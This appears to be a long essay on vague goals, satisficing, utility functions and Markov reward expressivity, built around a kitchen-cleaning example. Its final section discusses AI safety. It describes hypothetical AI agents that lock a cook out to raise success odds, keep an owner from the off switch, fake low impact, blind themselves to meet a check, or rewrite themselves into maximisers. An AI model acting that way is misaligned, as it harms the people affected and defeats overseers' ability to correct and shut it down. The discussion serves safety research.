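This solution requires rejecting Non-Segmentation, because in Elson's model turning the dial from 10 to 11 makes the man worse off even if it is the only turn anyone ever offers him. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell accepts this. In *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), he argues that if 100 turns together are not worth the money, at least the hundredth is not worth it on its own, assuming that later turns are no better value than earlier ones.

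The arithmetic is sound if each setting has a value, because the value of all 100 turns is then the sum of the values of each turn. But that assumes the self-torturer has a utility function, which Tenenbaum and Raffman deny. Chappell's better argument is about what people care about. Suppose that a life stops counting as "relatively pain-free" somewhere between 20 and 25 units of pain. It would be very odd to prefer going from 0 to 19 units over going from 19 to 25 just because the phrase no longer applies after the second increase.

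The self-torturer's best defence is that he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued in 1997 that the difference exists anyway. In their version, he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one. From one setting to the next, the share of trials in which he says "moderately painful" instead of "slightly painful" might rise from 3.7% to 4%. This rise would be evidence that the next setting hurts slightly more on average. If he adds up such differences, he will eventually find a turn that isn't worth $10,000.

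Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe it on other occasions. They also point to cases in which nothing accumulates. Suppose every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. A maximiser with stable preferences faces the same choice every time, so unless she is exactly indifferent, she must smoke either every cigarette or none. But someone who smokes a few and then quits doesn't seem irrational.

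This last intuition is weaker for kitchen hygiene. Suppose Ana runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of making someone ill each time she doesn't disinfect her chopping board. Over 1,000 evenings the risk adds up to almost 10%, but she also saves the trouble 1,000 times. If saving the trouble is worth the risk once, it isn't obvious why it should stop being worth it later. Cases involving imperceptible differences in pain are harder to dismiss. Elson concedes that his account doesn't solve them and that they are a problem for everyone.

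### Vague goals and graded goals

In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell doubts that people have goals like the shepherd's. The shepherd wants to find his way, and a given pile of stones will either guide him or be so small that he overlooks it. Nobody cares whether the pile counts as a "cairn". An author values every improvement to her book, so she isn't aiming for some vague level of quality. Someone who wants a restful night would like it to be more restful rather than less. Chappell recommends checking whether a vague word describes what a person ultimately wants or is just a convenient label for a graded desire. He allows that a child on her first flight who longs to be inside a cloud may be an exception.

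Elson's distinction between binary and comparative goals suggests a way to test this. If the shepherd has left it too late to build a cairn, he has no reason to move any stones, because his goal is binary. The self-torturer wants less pain, which is a comparative goal, so even after he has gone too far he has a reason not to go further. Suppose Ana's friend will arrive in ten minutes and the kitchen is too dirty to get clean enough by then. If Ana only wants it clean enough, she should carry on reading. Many people would at least clear the worktop, which suggests that they also want a dirty kitchen to be less dirty.

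That doesn't mean a cleaner kitchen always serves their goal better. Ana may not care whether the overnight machine leaves the kitchen clean enough or spotless. If so, cleanliness matters to her up to a point and then gradually stops mattering. For a goal like this, the argument against wiping fails even if no single minute of wiping makes the kitchen clean enough, because each minute still improves a dirty kitchen. She has a reason to start, and vagueness affects only when she stops. By then another minute matters so little that she can't make a serious mistake about when to stop.

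Chappell's strategy therefore solves much of the puzzle about ordinary cleaning, but probably not all of it. Suppose Ana has promised her flatmate that the kitchen will be clean enough by midnight. If she wants to keep her word, she cares whether the kitchen meets that description, just as the child cares whether she is in a cloud. Chappell might say that Ana really cares about her flatmate's reaction, but a conscientious person would want to keep the promise even if her flatmate never found out. Contracts and instructions can also make a vague phrase matter in its own right.

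### When to put the book down

Suppose Ana's goal is binary, keeping her promise is worth 100 to her, and each minute of reading is worth 1. Twenty minutes of cleaning would clearly not be enough, and forty clearly would.

If there is a sharp line but she doesn't know where it is, she might think that the number of minutes required is equally likely to be any whole number from 21 to 40. While she has more than 40 minutes left, she can read for another minute without lowering her chance of keeping the promise. After that, each minute of reading gains her 1 but lowers that chance by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of 5, so she should start with 40 minutes left. As Elson says, this is an ordinary decision under uncertainty, and the paradox disappears.

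If there is no line, Ana has twenty acceptable ways of drawing one and no probabilities to assign to them. Elson suggests that in such a case the self-torturer should pick any setting in the borderline zone, since each might be the best and none is definitely better than another. That would be poor advice for Ana. Compared with reading all evening, starting with 21 minutes left is worth 79 if 21 minutes count as enough, and −21 on the other nineteen ways of drawing the line. Starting with 40 minutes left is worth 60 on all twenty. Elson recognises such exceptions, and thinks that someone should take a definite 80 over an option for which it is indeterminate whether she gets 100 or 10. By the same reasoning, Ana should start with 40 minutes left.

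Even the figure of 40 minutes is more exact than her goal. If 40 minutes of cleaning are clearly enough, 39 probably are too, and there may be no definite point at which "clearly enough" begins. Ana has to start around that point, but her promise doesn't determine the exact minute.

Tenenbaum is right about that much, and also that Ana can be perfectly rational without a more exact goal. But this doesn't show that satisficing is the only rule she could use. She could settle on 40 minutes, or give weights to the twenty ways of drawing the line, and then maximise. Elson has shown that a vague standard doesn't force a maximiser to read until midnight, but not that Ana already had a function to maximise. She would have to supply the exact start of the clear cases, or the weights, herself.

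## When no function can represent the goal

Ana's promise to her flatmate left her with twenty ways to draw the line, and she could maximise once she had picked one or weighted them. Some preferences have no utility function that represents them, however she fills in the details.

### Differences too small to notice

The mildest case involves differences that a person can't detect. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes an example from the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is offered 401 cups, starting at one cube, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. He will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but prefer the first to the last.

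If a person is indifferent between two options, a utility function must give them the same number. The coffee drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, so every cup would get the same number. But he isn't indifferent between the first cup and the last, so no ordinary utility function can represent his preferences. Unlike the self-torturer, who prefers each setting to the one before, he never prefers the sweeter cup, so his preferences don't run in a circle.

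Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, kept the function and added a margin. For some function u and some positive number δ, a person prefers X to Y if and only if

u(X) > u(Y) + δ.

Suppose Ana prefers fewer smudges on her worktop but only notices differences of more than three. Let u be minus the number of smudges and let δ be 3. She is then indifferent between 0 smudges and 3, and between 3 and 6, but she prefers 0 to 6. Luce also let the margin δ vary. For example, Ana might notice two extra smudges on a clean worktop but not on a filthy one.

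Luce's name for a preference relation of this kind is a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, a function with a fixed margin exists exactly when the preferences meet three conditions:

1. Nobody prefers an option to itself.
2. If someone prefers W to X and Y to Z, then she also prefers W to Z or Y to X.
3. If she prefers W to X and X to Y, then any further option is either worse than W or better than Y.

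Suzuki describes choosing with a margin as a typical example of satisficing, but unlike Simon's version, it compares each option with the best one available. Offered worktops with 10, 12 and 20 smudges, Ana would accept the first two because neither is noticeably worse than the best, even if all three were too dirty to cook on. The margin is also sharp, so it describes what she can notice, not what she vaguely requires. This is a poor example for the no-function claim because adding one number, δ, to the function u is enough to work out all her preferences.

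### Gaps and circles

A margin doesn't help when preferences have larger gaps. Suppose Ana scores the hob and floor of each of four kitchens out of 10. The last two columns combine these scores, one counting the hob double and the other counting the floor double.

| Kitchen | Hob | Floor | Hob counts double | Floor counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 | 21 | 15 |
| Q | 7 | 3 | 17 | 13 |
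| R | 5 | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| S | 2 | 7 | 11 | 16 |

Ana prefers P to Q and Q to R, because their floors are the same and their hobs differ. She has no view on how S compares with any of them. If a function with a margin of δ represented these preferences, P would score more than δ above Q, and Q more than δ above R, so P and R would be more than 2δ apart. But S would have to score within δ of both P and R, so they could be at most 2δ apart. These requirements contradict each other, so no such function exists.

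A set of functions can represent Ana's preferences. She prefers one kitchen to another exactly when every function in the set gives it the higher number. Both functions in the table rank P above Q and Q above R, but they rank S differently against each of the others, which matches her preferences. The set rules out taking Q when she can have P, but it doesn't settle the choice between P and S. Economists have studied utility without completeness since at least Robert Aumann's work in 1962.

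None of these devices can represent circular preferences, like Ana's between mopping, dusting and scrubbing. Adding a margin only increases the amount by which each number must exceed the next, and the same impossible condition would apply to every function in a set. If preferences are complete and transitive, a function can represent them over any finite list of options. Suzuki cites a theorem, going back to the mathematician Georg Cantor, that extends this result to infinite lists whose items can be numbered first, second, third and so on.

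### A reward for each step

Ana's goal may have a utility function and still be impossible to express in the form a machine uses. In reinforcement learning, at each step an agent is in some *state*, such as facing the left half of a worktop. It takes an *action*, such as wiping lengthwise, and receives a numerical reward. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Training pushes the agent towards a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

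The standard reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that maximising a total of rewards captures everything we mean by goals and purposes.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define tasks without mentioning reward so that they can test how much a Markov reward can express. One of their definitions treats a task as a set of acceptable policies, which suits a satisficer well. A reward expresses such a task if every acceptable policy earns the same total and every other policy earns less. They prove that some tasks have no such reward.

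Suppose Ana has a steel worktop that looks streaky unless all the strokes go the same way. Her robot wipes the left half and then the right, and can wipe each half lengthwise or crosswise. She doesn't mind which direction it uses, as long as the halves match. Let a and b be the rewards for wiping the left half lengthwise and crosswise, and c and d the corresponding rewards for the right half.

| Left half | Right half | Total reward | Acceptable? |
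|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthwise | Lengthwise | a + c | Yes |
| Crosswise | Crosswise | b + d | Yes |
| Lengthwise | Crosswise | a + d | No |
| Crosswise | Lengthwise | b + c | No |

If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both directions must be optimal on each side. The reward on the right can't depend on what the robot did on the left, so the mixed policies are optimal too. Algebraically, the two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, as do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Discounting shrinks c and d by the same factor, so the result still holds.

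Abel and colleagues mention "always move the same direction" as a task on a grid. Their two-state example requires a different action in each state. If we swap the names of the actions in one state, it becomes Ana's example.

Ana could avoid the problem by choosing a direction herself and rewarding only lengthwise strokes. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal, provided that the policy always takes the same action in the same state. With this reward, the robot would do acceptable work. But if a bread bin made lengthwise strokes impossible on the right half, the robot would still earn its reward for wiping the left half lengthwise and would wipe the right half crosswise. This would leave streaks, although wiping everything crosswise would have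 been fine. Skalse and Abate also note that training rarely gives a robot the best possible policy, so a reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

A looser test requires only that every acceptable policy earn more than every unacceptable one. Ana's matching strokes fail this test too, because the acceptable policies' combined reward still equals that of the unacceptable ones. Other tasks pass it. Suppose the robot can wipe or skip each half, and Ana accepts anything except skipping both. No Markov reward can make the three acceptable policies tie without giving the fourth the same total. But a reward of 1 for each wiped half passes the looser test, because it gives the acceptable policies 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one 0. A robot that maximises this reward will always wipe both halves, even though Ana would accept just one.

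To estimate how often a task has no suitable reward, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Such tasks are therefore unlikely to be confined to contrived cases, but people don't choose their goals at random, so the results are weak evidence of how many household tasks would have no suitable reward.

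The researchers also devised an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but the designer has to know the environment in detail to use it. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a reward that suits Ana's kitchen may not suit her mother's.

### Several rewards at once

Ana might try separate rewards for the hob and the floor. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. That rules out most versions of Simon's idea of a separate cut-off for each attribute. Suppose the robot has three policies, with these average scores:

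- 5 for the hob and 5 for the floor
- 8 for the hob and 2 for the floor
- 2 for the hob and 8 for the floor

If Ana requires at least 5 for each, only the balanced policy passes. But whatever weights she uses, its weighted sum is the average of the two lopsided policies' sums, so at least one of them scores at least as high.

Skalse and Abate prove that the same limit applies to ranking policies by how many cut-offs they reach, and to maximising one reward while keeping another above a floor. It also applies to ranking policies by their lowest score, which is how Bellman and Zadeh combined fuzzy goals. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as when every policy reaches every cut-off.

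Ana may also want each extra bit of cleaning to count for less as the robot does more. Skalse and Abate show that, with the usual discounting, no Markov reward can apply any of the standard forms of diminishing returns to an existing total reward. They also discuss goals that depend on what the agent could do rather than what it does. Ana might, for example, tell the robot never to leave the kitchen in a state from which it couldn't be made ready by breakfast. A Markov reward can express this for any one known kitchen if someone works out in advance which states are recoverable there, but no single reward works for every kitchen.

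Several rewards kept separate can represent some goals that a single reward can't. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) defines a policy as acceptable if its expected total for each reward reaches that reward's floor. In Ana's case, the robot could earn one point for wiping the left half lengthwise and one for wiping the right half crosswise. The matching policies both earn exactly 1 point, and the mixed policies earn 2 and 0, so neither maximising nor minimising points would produce a matching policy. But two floors can together require exactly 1 point, if one is set at 1 for the points and the other at −1 for a second reward equal to minus the points.

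Miura proves that this approach works for any set of policies that always take the same action in the same state, as long as no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. Two different policies can behave identically if they differ only in what the robot would do in a state it never reaches. The designer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies, though in a realistic kitchen that could still be an enormous number. The agent doesn't have to maximise anything, because any policy that reaches the minimum set for each reward will do, as in Simon's model.

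The floors apply to expected totals, so they constrain the average evening rather than each one. A robot that left the hob spotless on half of all evenings and filthy on the rest could meet a floor that Ana had meant for every evening.

### What memory can repair

The robot with the streaky worktop can fix the problem simply by remembering which way it wiped the left half. Its state on the right is then either "right half, after lengthwise" or "right half, after crosswise", and a reward of 1 for matching the earlier direction expresses the task exactly. The reward is still Markov because the current state now includes that direction. A function could therefore represent Ana's goal, but the robot's original description of its situation was too coarse to define one.

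Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out how general this remedy is. They start from preferences over histories (everything the agent observes and does) and over gambles between histories. They prove that a single Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express these preferences if and only if five conditions hold. The first two are completeness and transitivity.

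The third, *independence*, requires that mixing two options equally with the same third option doesn't change which one a person prefers. If Ana prefers a tidy kitchen to a spotless one, she must also prefer a coin toss between tidy and greasy to a coin toss between spotless and greasy. The fourth, a form of *continuity*, requires that there be a break-even gamble like the one that fixed the utility of Ana's spotless kitchen at 6.

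The fifth condition concerns time. Suppose Ana prefers one continuation of the evening, A, to another, B. If the same step t comes before both, her preference for A over B may shrink by a factor that depends on t, but it can't reverse. In symbols, the utility of a step t followed by a history h has to take the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is the discount. The matching strokes violate this condition, because a lengthwise stroke on the left makes Ana prefer lengthwise on the right, and a crosswise stroke makes her prefer crosswise.

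If only the first four conditions hold, a reward still exists, but it has to read the whole history. Take the utility function over histories, and let the reward for each step be the amount by which that step raises utility:

reward for t after h = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total equals the utility of the complete history, apart from a constant.

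Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute the reward this remedy requires. Abel and colleagues add that learning gets much harder as the history gets longer. The designer also has to know u first, and if u may be any function of the history, it could be the trivial one that fits any behaviour.

Ordinary cleaning probably needs little memory. A robot that can see the worktop can judge how clean it is without knowing how it got that way, and a clock would let the robot keep to a time limit. The missing history is therefore a weak reason to doubt that a reward function can represent a goal about the kitchen's final state.

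Memory doesn't help with goals that break independence. Suppose a café manager wants the kitchen to pass inspection on at least 90% of nights, at the lowest cost that achieves this. With careful cleaning, the kitchen passes every night and cleaning costs £40 a night. With quick cleaning, it passes on 80% of nights and cleaning costs £20, so she prefers careful cleaning. Then suppose a coin toss each night decides whether the crew follows her choice or cleans carefully anyway. If she chooses careful cleaning, the kitchen still passes every night at a cost of £40. If she chooses quick cleaning, it passes on 90% of nights at an average cost of £30, so she prefers quick cleaning. Mixing careful cleaning into both options in equal measure has reversed her preference, which independence rules out.

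Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that their theorem doesn't cover goals that set a minimum for an average. Even a complete record of one night's work can't fix this, because it doesn't show how often the kitchen would pass. We could conclude either that the manager's rule is defective or that independence is too strict for such rules. Many organisations set targets like hers, and it isn't obvious what mistake they are making.

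### Trading into a loss

Defenders of utility functions argue more generally that such preferences are defective because someone who has them can trade her way to a loss. The stamp collector with circular preferences lost 30 cents this way. They make a similar argument against gaps in preferences.

Suppose Ana has booked a cleaner to scrub the hob and wipe the oven door. She has no preference between that and having the floor mopped. Dropping the oven door would make the first job slightly worse, but she would still have no preference between it and the floor. The cleaning company makes two offers:

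1. It offers to mop the floor instead of doing the hob and oven door. Ana has no objection and accepts.
2. It then offers to do the hob alone instead of the floor. Again she has no objection and accepts.

She ends up with the hob alone, which she considers worse than the hob and oven door she started with. If she had a complete ranking, one of the swaps would have been for the worse, and she would have refused it.

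Ana's preferences allow both swaps but don't require her to make either. Someone with circular preferences is in a worse position, because she prefers each new option to the one she has. Like the stamp collector, Ana can also look ahead and refuse to complete the sequence.

A defender of completeness can answer that being able to avoid the loss isn't enough if nothing in Ana's preferences makes her avoid it. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences should avoid such losses by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Ana may swap the hob and oven door for the floor, but she then refuses the hob alone, because she considers it worse than the hob and oven door she turned down.

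In a series of swaps with known results, this policy never makes Ana refuse something she prefers to what she has, if her preferences are transitive. Suppose she holds Y, has turned down X, and is offered Z, which she prefers to Y. The policy would block Z only if she preferred X to Z. But then she would also prefer X to Y, so the policy would already have stopped her from choosing Y.

The same policy protects someone who has a margin of indifference. Without it, Ana could swap a worktop with no smudges for one with 3, swap that for one with 6, and then pay to get the first one back. Under the policy, she refuses the second swap. The policy can also stop a collector with circular preferences from losing money, but only by making her refuse a stamp that she prefers to the one she has.

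Thornley's larger point is that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's don't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will suffer a loss it could have avoided. They assume completeness and derive a utility function from it.

The policy has a drawback. Two people with the same preferences, the same booking and the same offer may have to choose differently because they turned down different things earlier. This conflicts with the view of many decision theorists that rational choice should depend only on what can still happen. But Ana's past refusals don't override her preferences, because her preferences alone don't settle the choice between the floor and the hob. A stronger worry is that a long series of refusals may leave her so little freedom that an observer could describe her later choices with a single ranking. Even then, the ranking would depend partly on the order in which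 the offers arrived, and a different order could have produced a different ranking.

Ana could also protect herself by picking one function from her set and always maximising it. Every function in the set ranks the hob and oven door above the hob alone, so she would never trade both for just the hob. She would then be a maximiser, but her preferences would not determine which function she picked. The threat of exploitation is therefore a serious objection to circular preferences but a weak one to gaps in preferences.

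### Where the acceptable set comes from

The proofs about acceptable policies all start from a list of those policies. Abel and colleagues treat every policy as either on the list or off it, and the list must be given before their procedure can be used to find a reward. Ana can say whether two wiping directions match, but it is harder to list the policies that count as "clean enough", because one that leaves 40 crumbs is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable.

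Miura's version is more flexible because its lists of acceptable and unacceptable policies need not cover every policy. Ana could list only the clear cases, but any reward and floor that fit both lists will also pass or fail each borderline policy. A floor that allows 30 crumbs and one that allows 50 give the same result in every clear case, so the lists provide no reason to choose one over the other.

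Requiring matching strokes causes a different problem, because no single Markov reward can express that requirement for a robot without memory, even though the requirement is perfectly precise. For crumbs, a suitable reward may exist however many Ana decides to allow.

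## A cut-off given to a maximising AI, and designs that do not maximise

Suppose Ana settles on 30 crumbs as her cut-off and buys a robot that can count crumbs. She wants the worktop clean enough at noon, and a cook will be using the kitchen all morning. Ana programs the robot to maximise a score that is 1 if the worktop has at most 30 crumbs at noon and 0 otherwise. This goal looks modest because the robot scores no higher for a spotless worktop, and nothing that happens after noon affects its score.

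The robot compares two plans:

| Plan | Probability that the worktop is clean enough at noon |
|---|---|
| Wipe once | 0.95 |
| Wipe three times and lock the cook out | 0.999 |

The expected value of this two-valued function is the probability of reaching the cut-off. The robot therefore locks the cook out in the corridor, because she might drop crumbs after the last wipe. Ana would never give up lunch to raise that probability by 0.049, but her function doesn't include lunch. Her cut-off limits how clean the worktop has to be, but not how much the robot will do to make success more likely.

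### The broom and the paperclips

*AI Alignment*, a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point with an enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. The broom has to fill a cauldron, and its utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. In the film it keeps pouring until the cauldron overflows.

Yudkowsky finds two faults in the function. It leaves out almost everything people care about besides the full cauldron, such as whether the workshop floods. This would be harmless if the broom could only leave the cauldron full or empty, but it matters once the broom has more options. The function also doesn't imply a finite amount of effort, because there is always some way to make a full cauldron slightly more likely. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by Nate Soares, adds that a broom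 already 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will still use any spare resources to become surer. It might pour more water in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

The worry about the brim is about what a word means, so a vague word can make the problem worse. If Ana says "clean enough" instead of naming a number, and the robot has no reason to limit its wiping, it will wipe until only 20 crumbs are left, which is clearly few enough, and then remove a few more in case it has miscounted.

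A more exact target doesn't help either. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still gains more by checking that there are ten than by stopping. A target range has the same problem. If Ana asks for between 20 and 40 crumbs, the robot has no reason to remove every crumb, but it can still recount them and keep the cook away from the worktop.

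According to the summary, an agent should also have less reason to build up resources when its time horizon is short and its goal takes few resources to achieve. Ana's deadline helps in this way, because the robot has nothing to gain after noon and so has no use for a factory that would take a year to build. But it can lock a door in two seconds, so a deadline that rules out long preparations still leaves time for short, harmful ones.

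The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the summary quotes, thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That may be a fair criticism of some stories about robots, but the robot in the kitchen example has no drive to dominate the cook. It locks her out because it is maximising, and 0.999 is more than 0.95.

### Charging for effort and side effects

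Ana could try to fix the function by subtracting 0.01 for each wipe. Wiping once then scores 0.94, and wiping three times behind a locked door scores 0.969, so the robot still locks the door. If wiping once behind a locked door would succeed with probability 0.99, that plan scores even higher, at 0.98. The penalty makes the robot wipe less but doesn't stop it from locking the cook out, because turning a key takes almost no effort.

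A penalty of more than 0.049 for locking the door would work in the original example. But Ana would have to think of the lock in advance, and the robot could instead hide the bread or tell the cook that lunch is cancelled.

A more general remedy is to penalise every side effect. Yudkowsky considers subtracting a measure of impact from the score, where impact is the difference between what happens if the robot acts and what would have happened if it had done nothing. This gives the robot a reason to cancel even the good effects of its work. In his example, an agent that cures someone's cancer would have a reason to ensure the patient still dies, so that the number of deaths stays the same. If Ana's cook refuses to work in a dirty kitchen, lunch is a side effect of cleaning, and the robot can cancel it by locking the cook out. An agent could also reduce its measured impact by making the world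 look as if the agent had done nothing.

An off switch raises similar difficulties. If Ana turns the robot off at eleven, it may fall short of the cut-off, so a maximiser has a reason to keep her away from the switch. Yudkowsky describes an attempt to remove that reason by adding a bonus that makes being switched off worth exactly as much to the robot as carrying on. The robot then behaves as if nobody will ever press the switch, so it has no reason to keep the switch connected.

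### Accepting any plan above a cut-off

Ana could keep the score and change how the robot uses it. If the robot accepts any plan with at least a 0.9 probability of success, it can wipe once and stop, and it no longer has to lock the door.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is less safe than it looks:

1. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. On average, then, a maximiser scores at least as well as a satisficer that is otherwise identical.
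2. So if a satisficer has a plan that would reach its cut-off, a maximiser in its place would reach the cut-off too.
3. Becoming a maximiser is therefore one way for the satisficer to reach its cut-off. For a system that can rewrite its own program, this may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

Armstrong thinks we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless other agents punish maximisers or designers have found a very careful way to forbid satisficers from becoming maximisers.

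The argument shows that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser, but not that it has to. As a commenter on the post pointed out, a satisficer that expects to reach its cut-off anyway has no reason to change. For example, Ana's robot can wipe once, which succeeds with probability 0.95, and doesn't need to do anything else.

Another commenter described a case in which the satisficer does have to change. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. The show tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses them she gets 10. As a satisficer, Sally would have to accept the 9, because it meets her target. Her expected prize before the toss is therefore

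½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

A maximiser would wait for the 10, which gives

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Only the maximiser's strategy reaches the target, so Sally turns herself into a maximiser. She could instead decide in advance to refuse the 9. A satisficer that chooses whole strategies instead of single moves would refuse it without rewriting itself, but in this game it would act exactly like a maximiser.

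Sally has this problem because she set her target so high. With a target of 8.5 or less, she could have remained a satisficer. Similarly, if Ana demanded a probability of 0.998, which ordinary behaviour could not reach, her robot would have to lock the door whether or not it was a maximiser.

The effect of a cut-off also depends on whether it applies to the expected score or to the score of each outcome. Armstrong's satisficer requires a certain expected score, and a commenter pointed out that long shots can meet such a requirement. Suppose Ana asks the robot for an expected total of at least 9 clean plates. A plan with a 1% chance of 1,000 clean plates and a 99% chance of none has an expected total of 10, so it passes. Capping the score of each outcome at 9 plates would prevent this, since the gamble would then have an expected score of only 0.09. But Armstrong points out that an agent with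 a capped score is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. It would work endlessly to make the ninth plate more certain.

Ana might also require that the robot's estimate of success never fall below 0.9 once it has reached that level. Armstrong had tried to design an agent like this and found that it could meet the requirement by blinding itself or turning itself off. If Ana's robot covered its camera, for example, it would not see any new crumbs that would lower its estimate.

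### Choosing among acceptable plans

The cut-off of 0.9 allows the robot either to wipe once or to lock the cook out, so something else has to determine which the robot does.

*Aligned AI Needs Slack*, another LessWrong post, describes this freedom as an advantage. An AI that is indifferent between a great many outcomes may find some among them that are good for people, and it has no incentive to trick its creators. A commenter replied that it has no incentive *not* to trick them either. He imagined an AI that gives every possible world a utility of 3. Everything it does depends on its tie-breaker, the part of its program that chooses between equally good options.

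Simon broke ties by taking the first satisfactory option. That works well for Ana, because people who want a clean worktop think of a cloth long before they think of a lock. A robot that searches for plans in a different order might find the lock first.

Ana could tell the robot to take the fastest acceptable plan. But it would then maximise speed, and the fastest way to reach 0.9 may be to lock the door before the cook arrives. She could instead tell it to choose at random, with an equal chance for each acceptable plan. The result would then depend on how many plans there are of each kind. If there are three ways to wipe a worktop and fifty ways to keep the cook out of the kitchen, the robot will probably keep the cook out.

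*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for an agent that chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction of its options, with all options counted equally. If one set of options is larger than another, roughly in the sense that it contains several copies of the smaller set, most ways of assigning scores make the agent at least as likely to choose from the larger set. Having power generally means having more options, so such agents tend to seek it. Ana's way of assigning scores may be an exception, but she can't rely on random choice alone to keep the robot harmless.

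She could also rule out the lock by adding a second cut-off, such as requiring that the cook be able to use the kitchen for at least 90% of the morning. One of Armstrong's commenters suggested that an agent with many such requirements would find it hard to neglect anything important, since the things people care about tend to be connected. Armstrong replied that several cut-offs can always be combined into one, by requiring the smallest margin above any of them to be positive. The resulting agent is still an ordinary satisficer. Adding requirements leaves fewer harmful plans, but the robot can still choose badly on anything Ana forgot to mention.

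### Quantilisers

In 2015, the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that chooses at random in a safer way. A *quantiliser* starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that someone trustworthy would take each possible action. It then follows three steps:

1. Rank the actions by expected score.
2. Keep the best fraction q of them, measured by their probability in the base distribution.
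3. Choose at random from that fraction, in proportion to the base probabilities.

If q is 1, the quantiliser just imitates the base behaviour. As q gets smaller it becomes more like a maximiser.

The design comes with a guarantee. Let P(a) be the base probability of an action a, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser takes it. Actions in the best fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest drop to zero. (An action on the boundary may be only partly included, which makes it less likely than that.) So for every action,

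Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of an action to people, where no cost is negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base behaviour.

Suppose Ana has records of how human cleaners spend their mornings. One cleaner in a thousand locks the cook out, which costs Ana 100. The other cleaners' plans cost her nothing.

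| Plan | Share of human cleaners | Probability of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe carelessly | 50% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Wipe once | 40% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Wipe twice | 9.9% | 0.98 | 0 |
| Wipe three times and lock the cook out | 0.1% | 0.999 | 100 |

With q = 0.1, the robot keeps the best 10%, which consists of the cleaners who wipe twice and the few who lock the door. It therefore wipes twice with probability 0.99 and locks the door with probability 0.01.

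| | Probability of success | Probability of locking the door | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cleaners | 0.878 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | 0.956 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Maximiser | 0.999 | 1 | 100 |

The quantiliser with q = 0.1 gets most of the available improvement with a hundredth of the maximiser's expected harm. Its expected harm is exactly ten times that of the human cleaners, the most the guarantee allows, because the only harmful plan also has the highest score.

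Ana never had to tell the robot that locking the door was bad. The guarantee covers any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, as long as trustworthy cleaners rarely cause it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the approach as appealing because it lets us trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it. Similarly, if only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a randomly chosen apple is very likely safe.

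Quantilisers also answer part of Armstrong's argument. Human cleaners almost never build a maximiser to do their work, so a robot that quantilises their behaviour with q = 0.1 will also build one very rarely, at most ten times as often as they do.

All of this depends on the base distribution. Suppose Ana has no records and gives each of the four plans a probability of 25%. Locking the door then makes up all of the best 10%, so the robot does it every time. The guarantee still holds, but it is worthless, because it only limits the expected cost to ten times 25, or 250, which is more than the cost of the worst possible outcome. And if the human cleaners are careless with bleach, the robot may be up to ten times as likely to be careless with it as they are.

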